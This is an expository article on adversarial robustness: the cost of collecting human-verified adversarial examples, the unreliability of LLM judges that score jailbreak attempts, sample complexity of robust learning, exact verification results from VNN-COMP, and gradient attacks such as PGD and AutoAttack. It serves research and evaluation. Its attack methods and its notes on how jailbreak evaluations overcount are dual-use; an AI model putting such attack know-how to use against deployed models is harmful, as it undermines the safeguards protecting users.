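*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about film and business reviews that nine automatic attacks had altered. A sentiment classifier mislabeled all the altered reviews. The participants gave 71.9% of them the original label, positive or negative. The figure was 87.5% for the best attack and 55.4% for each of the two worst, compared with 50% for guessing.

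The readers made mistakes too, since they agreed with the official label on only 88.8% of the unaltered reviews. If they were equally accurate on altered reviews, and an altered review that lost its original label had the opposite one, the share $k$ that kept its label satisfies

$$0.719 = 0.888\,k + 0.112\,(1-k),$$

which gives $k \approx 0.78$. About a fifth of the attacks' apparent successes were therefore not adversarial examples, and the readers also rejected some that were.

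Having several people read each text makes the check more reliable. A single reader who is right 89% of the time would accept 11% of the texts whose label has really changed. If at least four of five readers must agree on the original label, and they make mistakes independently, the check accepts fewer than one in 1,000 of these texts and still accepts about 90% of those whose label hasn't changed. In practice, an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead several readers at once, so the improvement is smaller.

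*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used this four-of-five rule for a test set of language-understanding tasks. One of its attacks, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 95% of the sentiment examples that the models originally got right, but only 9% yielded an example that survived all the filters. Automatic filters removed most of the rest, for instance because an example fooled one model but not two others, or because the attack changed too many words. Across most attacks, these filters removed 60–80% of the examples. Of those that remained, 30–40% failed to get four matching votes, and another 20–30% got a majority for a different label. The readers therefore confirmed roughly 30–50% of what they saw, so each accepted example took about 10 to 17 readings.

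A machine can do this check more cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. For chatbots, a wrong answer often means complying with a harmful request, and researchers commonly use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether the chatbot complied. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that one such judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

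This test is harsh because it leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge had already classified as harmless. But a dataset builder who relies on a judge collects the responses it flags. More attempts on the same request also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless responses is 63%. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

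### The cost of an accepted example

Let $s$ be the cost of one attempt, $p$ the chance that it fools the model, $v$ the cost of checking a candidate, and $q$ the chance that the check confirms it. Fooling the model once takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so each candidate costs $s/p$ to find and $v$ to check. Only a share $q$ of the candidates passes, so an accepted example costs

$$\frac{s/p + v}{q}.$$

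Suppose a person writes examples by hand, with the invented values $s$ = 1 minute, $v$ = 2 minutes, $q$ = 0.6 and $p$ = 0.30. Finding a candidate takes 3.3 minutes and checking it takes 2, and dividing the total by 0.6 gives 8.9 minutes per example. If the developer then makes the model more robust and $p$ falls to 0.15, each example takes 14.4 minutes, and 10,000 examples take 2,407 hours instead of 1,481. The time rises by 63% rather than doubling because each check takes as long as before. If $p$ keeps falling, searching takes up most of the time, and the total roughly doubles each time $p$ halves.

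The table compares this writer with an automatic attack that needs one second per attempt. All the values are invented.

| Search and check | $s$ | $p$ | $v$ | $q$ | Cost per accepted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes, person checks | 1 min | 0.30 | 2 min | 0.6 | 8.9 min |
| Same, more robust model | 1 min | 0.15 | 2 min | 0.6 | 14.4 min |
| Machine attacks, person checks | 1 s | 0.90 | 2 min | 0.6 | 3.4 min |
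| Same, much more robust model | 1 s | 0.09 | 2 min | 0.6 | 3.6 min |
| Machine attacks, machine checks | 1 s | 0.90 | about 0 | 1 | 1.1 s |

When a machine searches and people check, making the model ten times harder to fool adds only 8% to the time needed. A faster attack saves little, because the time can't fall below $v/q$, which is 3.3 minutes here. The time drops to seconds only when a machine also does the checking, as it does for small changes to images.

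$q$ will probably fall as the model improves, although the formula treats it as fixed. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that people sometimes disagree about the correct label, and that collecting only examples a model gets "wrong" can also collect examples with disputed labels. In the first row of the table, 100 attempts produce 30 candidates, of which checkers confirm 18. Suppose the other 12 are mislabeled and the model's answers to them were sensible. A more robust model would still disagree with those 12 labels. If its genuine failures fall from 18 to 9 per 100 attempts, there are 21 candidates, $q$ is 0.43, and each accepted example takes 15.8 minutes. If they fall to 1, the builder spends 100 minutes on attempts and 26 on checking 13 candidates to get a single example. Without the check, 12 of the 13 examples in the dataset would be mislabeled. The paper notes that,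 in the extreme case, a careful human could score 0% on an adversarial test set.

Better tools can reduce the time needed to collect a dataset. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked people to write questions that would fool a question-answering model, and gave them a second model that suggested questions they could accept, change or reject. They report that the assistants sped up the work by more than 30% and raised the rate of fooling the model more than fivefold. Suppose both gains occur together, so that $s$ falls from 1 minute to 0.7 and $p$ rises from an invented 0.06 to 0.30. With $v$ and $q$ as before, the time required falls from 31 minutes to 7. Bartolo and colleagues also say that models trained on adversarially collected data are considerably harder for people to fool, so training on one dataset makes the next one slower to collect.

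### Near-duplicates and coverage

The formula counts every accepted example equally, even if it is almost identical to an earlier one. Near-duplicates take very little computation to produce. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so if it gives an image the wrong label by a clear margin, it gives the same wrong label to very similar images. Choosing 100 colour values in such an image and changing each by one brightness step or leaving it alone produces $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, versions. If the margin is large enough, all of them are adversarial examples that show the same failure, and the builder doesn't need another search to find them.

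An experiment by Yehuda and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a dataset grows mainly through variants. They trained a network to decide whether one database query's results always include another's, which is an NP-complete problem. A theorem prover, which can take exponential time, labelled a set of seed problems. The researchers then made 99 variants of each seed by applying linear-time rewrites that keep the label, such as merging two variables. After training on 15 million examples, the network was right on 94.2% of test problems made in the same way from new seeds.

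They then tested it on all 537 million pairs of queries of one small size, where always answering "no" would score over 90%, and on 250,000 larger pairs, split about equally between the two answers. Accuracy was lower on the small pairs and lowest on the large ones. These test sets also had a different mix of query sizes from the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the variants. It does show that a large dataset can have poor coverage even when the model scores high on a test set from the same generator.

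New kinds of failure take longer to find as the dataset grows. Suppose a model has 100 equally common kinds of failure and each accepted example shows one of them at random. At 8.9 minutes per example, finding 50 kinds takes about 69 examples and ten hours. Finding all 100 takes about 519 examples and 77 hours, including almost 15 hours for the last kind. These numbers are also invented, and the search would take longer if some kinds were rarer than others. A kind that appears once in 10,000 accepted examples takes 1,481 hours to find on average. Nobody knows the number of kinds in advance, so a long run of repeats doesn't prove that the dataset is complete.

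Human annotators also tend to repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues warn that they often write with minimal effort and take shortcuts, which can limit the range of language in their examples. Paying for more examples under the same instructions may therefore increase the dataset's size more than its variety.

### How many ordinary examples robust learning needs

Another theorem concerns the number of ordinary labelled examples needed to train a robust model. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that robust learning can require far more of these examples than standard learning.

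In their main model, there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an input with $d$ coordinates is

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise},$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length about $\sqrt d$, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The noise is large, with $\sigma$ up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Even so, a single labelled example is enough for ordinary learning. The linear classifier with weights $w = yx$ has an error of at most 1% with high probability.

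For example, let $d = 10{,}000$, let every coordinate of $\theta$ be 1 or −1, and let $\sigma = 5$. The noise in each coordinate is five times the signal, so a single coordinate is almost useless. But when all the coordinates are added up, the score of a new input averages about 10,000 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are very rare.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can lower this score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Because $w$ comes from one noisy example, most of its weights are largely noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. With $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the attacker can subtract about 10,200, which cancels the average score and makes the classifier wrong about half the time. Averaging four labelled examples reduces the noise, so the attacker can subtract only about 5,400. This leaves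 an average score of about 4,600, which is over three times the new standard deviation of about 1,350, so the robust error is well below 1%.

Schmidt and colleagues show that for $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, averaging about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, up to a constant factor, is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. They also prove that, at the upper end of the noise range and for a random $\theta$, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2 if the number of examples $n$ satisfies

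$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for some constant $c$. Always giving the same answer has a robust error of exactly 1/2, so with this little data no algorithm can do noticeably better than that. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows roughly like $\sqrt d$, although ordinary learning still needs only one.

The proof uses the learner's best estimate $\bar z$ of $\theta$, which has small coordinates when there are few examples. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of one class are centred on $\bar z$ and those of the other on $-\bar z$. If every coordinate of $\bar z$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can shift both classes to the same centre, where no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker can use one fixed shift per class, whatever the learning algorithm, and doesn't have to search for a new perturbation for each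 input.

This result does not depend on NP-completeness. It limits what a learner can infer from the examples, so it holds even with unlimited computing power and would still hold if P equalled NP. A developer cannot avoid this limit by making many adversarial versions of the same training examples, because these add no information about $\theta$.

How much extra data robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Adding a similar thresholding step to neural networks greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white,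 but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

Schmidt and colleagues' experiments on adversarial training fit this pattern. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. These experiments show that robustness needed more data with the training methods of 2018, but not that every method would need as much. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may be less noisy than those in their model, or that an algorithm with built-in knowledge of images could need fewer examples. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey,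 calls the difference in required examples the "sample complexity gap" and cites later work by Dan and colleagues on why it arises in Gaussian models.

Bubeck and colleagues found that a modest number of examples can determine a robust classifier. The Gaussian result is compatible with this, since $\sqrt d$ is only 100 when $d$ is 10,000. But the obstacle in their constructed tasks is computation, whereas in the Gaussian model the computation is a simple average and the developer may lack data.

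## Exact search on trained networks

An exact search can't try every activation pattern, even on a small trained network. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives about $10^{90}$ patterns. Yet current exact solvers, known as complete verifiers, settle most questions about these networks within seconds, because most patterns never occur inside the region being searched and a quick estimate can often rule out a large share of the rest at once.

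### Bounding and branching

Take a network with two inputs and four ReLUs, and let $m$ be the score of the original label minus the score of its only rival:

$$m = \max(0,\ 3.5 - x_1) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 3).$$

The search covers all points within max-norm distance 1 of $(0,0)$, so both inputs range from −1 to 1. The value of $m$ at $(0,0)$ is 3.5, and an adversarial example is a point in this region where $m$ is negative.

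The verifier first computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on each unit's weighted sum $s$. The first unit's sum lies between 2.5 and 4.5, so it is always on, and the verifier can replace it with $3.5 - x_1$. The last unit's sum lies between −5 and −1, so it is always off, and the verifier can remove it. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). The two middle units are unstable because their sums range from −2 to 2, so each could be on or off. Fixing the two stable units reduces the number of possible on-off patterns from 16 to four.

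For each unstable unit, a mixed-integer solver adds a variable $\delta$ that is 1 for on and 0 for off. It then describes the unit's output $y$ with four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge s, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le s - l\,(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $y = s$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $y = 0$. If the solver temporarily allows fractions for $\delta$, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. The output can then lie anywhere between the true ReLU and the straight line

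$$y \le \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l},$$

which is $(s+2)/2$ for both middle units. The result is a lower bound on $m$ that may be too pessimistic but is never too optimistic.

The simplest bound treats each unit separately. The first contributes at least 2.5 and each middle unit subtracts at most 2, so $m$ is at least −1.5. This doesn't prove safety, and it ignores that $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ can't both equal 2. The straight lines account for this by limiting the sum of the two middle units to $x_1 + 2$, because $x_2$ cancels out. So $m$ is at least $1.5 - 2x_1$, which is −0.5 at worst. The true minimum is 0.5.

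To close the gap, the verifier branches on an unstable unit. Where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the second unit is off, and the straight line for the third gives a bound of 0.5, which is enough to verify that half. Where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier also splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. Both resulting cases are linear with a minimum of 0.5, so the proof needs three cases instead of 16.

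This method is called branch and bound. On a large network, a bound that settles one case early can eliminate a huge number of patterns. When the bounds stay inconclusive, each further split can double the work, which leads to the exponential worst case.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds backwards through the network, tightens them by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent, and processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics card (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). It mostly avoids solving a separate linear program for each case.

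### From days to seconds

The aircraft networks, called ACAS Xu, take five measurements of two aircraft's relative position and movement and recommend a turn to avoid a collision. Researchers check ten properties, such as whether a network ever gives certain advice in a given region of inputs. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, making 186 questions. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In that competition, three verifiers answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. One entrant, α,β-CROWN, typically took about two seconds to complete a proof and about a third of a second to find a counterexample, excluding start-up time. One of the harder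 proofs took it 13 seconds and took another entrant 67 seconds.

Part of this progress comes from graphics cards rather than better algorithms. ACAS Xu also has only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into smaller boxes instead of splitting on ReLUs. That is much less practical for an image with thousands of pixel values.

Image classifiers were harder for early solvers to verify. Xiao and colleagues report that Reluplex could not feasibly verify even a small MNIST network. They used a faster mixed-integer solver by Tjeng and colleagues, later known as MIPVerify, on an adversarially trained MNIST network with a radius of 0.1. With a limit of one hour per image, it proved only 19 of the first 100 images safe and took an average of 2,970 seconds per image. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images would take almost a year on one machine.

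The annual VNN-COMP competition is now the best evidence of what exact search can do. Organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. In 2025, α,β-CROWN placed first of seven ranked tools (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, solved 3,108.

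The 94% covers very different problems. Almost a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, while others concern VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, but some of these allow changes to only one pixel, so few units can switch. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

The competition also includes 3-SAT formulas written as ReLU networks, much like those in the hardness proof. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half are unsatisfiable. Four verifiers solved all 100 formulas under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per formula. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the worst case. Two other verifiers found a solution to every satisfiable formula but couldn't prove any of the others unsatisfiable.

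The same imbalance appears in trained networks. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program that runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without branching. The table compares its results with the winner's.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
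| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 |
| Networks trained to be verifiable | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |

SuperSimple, the basic program, found nearly every adversarial example that the winner found, but far fewer proofs. Someone who only wants adversarial examples therefore gets little from the part of exact search that takes the most computation on these networks. The comparison exaggerates the gap in proofs for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, because those benchmarks exclude images that simple bounds could already prove safe. SuperSimple was also at a disadvantage because it ran without a graphics card.

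Memory also limits exact search. A verifier that adjusts the slope of every bound must store the slopes for every case it processes in parallel. For an MNIST network with six layers of 256 units, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights took up about 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. When they divided only the weights between two graphics cards, the bounds stayed identical. Peak memory per card fell by 34–39% on wide networks without branching, but with branching each card needed 1,541 megabytes, compared with 1,537 for a single card.

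Their other method divides the bound calculations as well and halves the memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on one very wide network. But on deeper networks it must use cruder bounds for some units, and for the six-layer network the final bounds were off by almost 800. Neither method makes verification faster. An early run seemed to show a 27-fold speedup, but this disappeared once the one-card and two-card versions did the same amount of work.

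### How robustness affects the time

In the four-unit network, the difficulty depends on the radius $r$. A calculation like the one above shows that the separate bounds prove safety up to $r = 0.7$ and the straight lines prove it up to 0.875. The nearest adversarial example is at distance $7/6$, or about 1.17. The verifier finishes without branching when $r$ is below 0.875. When $r$ is above 1.17, a single gradient step from the centre reaches $(r, 0)$, which is an adversarial example. The verifier has to branch only when $r$ is between these two values.

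This suggests that questions are hardest when the radius is slightly below the true distance to the decision boundary, where no adversarial example exists but the bounds are too loose to show it. The competition results give this some indirect support. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, the proposers discarded every image for which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded and every image that simple bounds could prove safe. α,β-CROWN succeeded on only 61.5% of the remaining 200 images within 100 seconds each. It succeeded on 80% for CIFAR-100, where the proposers removed the easy proofs but kept some images with adversarial examples. But the networks differ too much for a clean comparison, and neither result relates the running time to the actual distance.

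If the pattern holds, making a fragile model somewhat more robust should slow exact search, because the solver must now prove that no adversarial example exists for some images where it used to find one in a fraction of a second. Making the model much more robust could make the search fast again if the bounds are tight enough to prove that robustness.

The tightness of the bounds depends on more than robustness. Xiao and colleagues showed this by first training their MNIST network to have many zero weights, which leaves the solver with fewer variables. The share of images it could prove safe rose from 19% to 89%, even though they had cut the time limit from an hour to two minutes. The average time fell from 2,970 to 12 seconds, and removing some ReLUs as well brought it down to 6.4 seconds. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 99.2% to 98.9%.

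They then added a term to the training loss that rewards stable units:

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the unit is stable, and the term is close to −1 because their product is positive. If the signs differ and both bounds are far from zero, the term is close to 1. In the example above, the term is almost exactly −1 for the first unit and 0.995 for the two middle units. Because the function is smooth, gradient descent can use it to push units towards stability during training.

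The average time fell to 0.49 seconds, about 13 times faster than without the extra term, and the share of images proven safe rose to 94.3%. Across their comparisons the speed-up ranged from 4 to 13 times. Networks trained for larger radii took longer and had fewer provably safe images:

| Dataset | Radius | Images proven safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 94.3% | 0.49 s |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 89.8% | 1.13 s |
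| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.7% | 2.78 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.9% | 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20.3% | 22.3 s |

It is also possible to make a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour at all. Inside the ball of radius 1, the first unit of the example network always outputs $3.5 - x_1$. We could replace it with

$$3.5 + \max(0,\ -x_1) - \max(0,\ x_1),$$

which gives the same output using two unstable units. The nearest adversarial example stays where it was, but the verifier now has four unstable units instead of two. A program called ReluSplitter makes stable units unstable in this general way, and the 2026 competition used it to create harder versions of older problems. The two best verifiers solved all 120 questions in that set, but another that had solved 96% of the ACAS Xu questions managed only 68%.

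More recent training methods produce larger networks with provable robustness, and solvers still need a lot of computing time to check them. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The solver ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (5%), and those alone took about 830 hours of computing.

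On CIFAR-10, the solver ran out of time more often at the smaller radius. At 2/255, it did so on 6.6% of images for one network and 14.3% for a wider one, compared with 1.3% for both at 8/255. One likely reason is that training for a large radius forces more units to be stable. A larger radius also makes adversarial examples more common, and these are usually quick to find. But training for a large radius lowers accuracy, and the networks for 8/255 classified only about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for those for 2/255.

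For the wider network at 2/255, the solver proved that 60.3% of the images were both correctly classified and safe. It left some images undecided despite a budget of up to 17 minutes per image, so the true share could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

### Using exact distances to test heuristics

Exact search can also be used to check how close heuristic attacks come to the nearest adversarial example. In the comparison of exact and heuristic search from the opening section, Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify as the exact solver and published the results as a dataset called UG100. Their seven heuristics were six published attacks and uniform random noise, and for each image they kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found.

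Spending more computing time on the attacks hardly helped. For MNIST, the average overestimate was 4.09% on the most thorough settings and 4.65% on the faster ones. For CIFAR-10, it was 2.21% and 2.04%. On the thorough settings, the attacks came within one brightness step (1/255) of the true distance for about 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

The errors were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the heuristic distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances, so one can correct most of the overestimate. Three of the attacks gave nearly as good a fit as all seven, and dropping random noise and the fast gradient sign method made almost no difference.

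These results held for networks with ordinary training, adversarial training and training for ReLU stability. But all were small, with at most about 80,000 parameters, because the exact solver becomes too slow on larger ones. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48–56% of images correctly. The CIFAR-100 networks in the competition have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and many more layers, so a gradient at the starting image may be less informative about where the nearest boundary lies. Marro and Lombardi caution that their figures may not apply to other data or to models with other defences.

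A heuristic can do badly on larger networks. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains networks with up to 1.7 million parameters and planted adversarial examples that gradient attacks are unlikely to find. In 2026, SuperSimple's attack found none of them, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45 across 60 questions and Vibecheck found 39. The 2–5% overestimate on small networks therefore can't be assumed to hold for networks in general. However, the benchmark's networks are artificial, so these results don't measure how often ordinary training hides adversarial examples.

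### When rounding breaks the guarantee

Most safety proofs apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round every result, usually to 32 bits, and the difference can be large enough to invalidate a proof. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $16{,}777{,}216 + 1$ rounds back to $16{,}777{,}216$. A unit that adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216 outputs 0, although a verifier using exact arithmetic would prove that it outputs 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Different software libraries and processors may add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce different labels on different machines.

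Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a tiny error can change the label of an input that lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. The competition's organisers therefore used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one verifier could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one. Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the verifier gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another verifier's proof.

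This makes the scoring reproducible, but the reference program rounds too. One entrant, PyRAT, addresses the problem more directly by accounting for rounding when it computes bounds on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 main track, the organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or missing a valid counterexample. False proofs are especially hard to catch because they come to light only if someone finds an adversarial example. On the vision transformer benchmark, the lower-ranked tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while the winner reported 123. The proposers had removed nearly all images with adversarial examples, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof.

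Another entrant, SobolBox, samples and optimises inputs without trying to prove safety, and reports the network as safe if the resulting outputs suggest that no violation exists. It earned credit for 204 such verdicts, and the organisers marked only two of its answers as wrong. A good record in the competition is therefore weak evidence that a tool's proofs are valid.

A few researchers have built verifiers that output proofs of safety that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term requirement for the competition. Checking the proofs would catch many bugs, but it would protect against rounding errors only if the proofs also covered the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network.

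## Gradient attacks on image classifiers

People search for adversarial examples by following the gradient when an image classifier is too large for exact solvers. Each step takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method from the opening section computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

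where $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. It takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss, one backward pass to compute its slope for every pixel, and another forward pass to see whether the label has changed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

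The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the perturbation ball back to its edge, and the search usually starts at a random point in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a radius of 8/255 and a step of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, so a pixel with brightness 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 97 and its slope keeps the same sign, it moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107 and then stops at 108. If the slope changes sign because other pixels have moved, the pixel turns back, which a one-step attack can't do.

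The forward pass in each step also checks whether the previous step changed the label. Checking the last step takes one extra forward pass, so $k$ steps take $k+1$ forward and $k$ backward passes. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the pixels takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Attacking one image therefore takes the equivalent of about 3 forward passes for one step, 21 for ten steps and 81 for forty.

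### Masked gradients

PGD can fail even when adversarial examples are close by, because the gradient may be zero or point the wrong way. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one common form of it to the cross-entropy loss, which most attacks use. Its gradient is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

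where $z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability it computes from the scores. If the correct label has a probability of almost 1, every term is almost zero.

Suppose the correct label's score is 200 higher than the runner-up's. The runner-up's probability is then about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This makes the gradient zero for every pixel, so PGD doesn't change the image. Dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change any label, but it reduces the gap to 2 and raises the runner-up's probability to about 12%, so the attack works again.

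A CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.3% of ordinary images correctly, and 79.7% after an attack on the cross-entropy loss. Other attacks reduced this to 40.2%. Croce and Hein showed that simply dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. For another defence, by Pang and colleagues, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while two other gradient attacks reduced it to zero.

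One warning sign is that an attack without gradients does better than an attack with them. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's output jumps as the input changes. The best gradient attack reduced the network's accuracy to 32.3%, while random search, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. The RobustBench leaderboard now lists an accuracy of 7.4% for this network, after 30 restarts of the random search.

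### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack. A classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

| Attack | Search method | Budget per image | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Gradient, any wrong label | 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD on DLR loss | Gradient, nine wrong labels in turn | 900 steps | 1,800 |
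| FAB | Gradient, looks for the smallest change | 900 steps | At least 1,800 |
| Square Attack | Random changes, sees only the scores | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the ball. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step tends to level off after a few steps, so running it for many steps doesn't make it a strong attack.

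The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss prevents the problem with large scores. In its basic form it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the three highest scores are 200, 0 and −50 and the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is $-200/250 = -0.8$. Dividing every score by 100 leaves it at −0.8.

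Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the model's developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, their figure was 0.03 points higher, but its developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image.

Because of these results, researchers wanted a common test. Developers had usually chosen and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and RobustBench uses it for every entry, so the scores are comparable.

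A defence can score well on a fixed test without being robust. *RobustBench* (2021) therefore invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. For example, MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, it seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

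### The cost of attacking a test set

WideResNet-28-10 is a common CIFAR-10 classifier with 36 million parameters. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that one forward pass takes 10.5 billion FLOPs, compared with 77.6 billion for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that $10^{30}$ FLOPs would keep 25,000 current GPUs busy for about 3,000 years, which is about $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second for each GPU. The times below assume this rate and cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Real attacks rarely use a GPU so fully, so they could take several times longer.

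| Attack | FLOPs, WideResNet-28-10 | GPU time, WideResNet-28-10 | GPU time, WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.7 s | 5.5 s |
| PGD, 10 steps | $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 5 s | 39 s |
| PGD, 40 steps | $8.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 20 s | 2.5 min |
| AutoAttack, full budget on every image | $9.2 \times 10^{17}$ | 37 min | 4.5 h |

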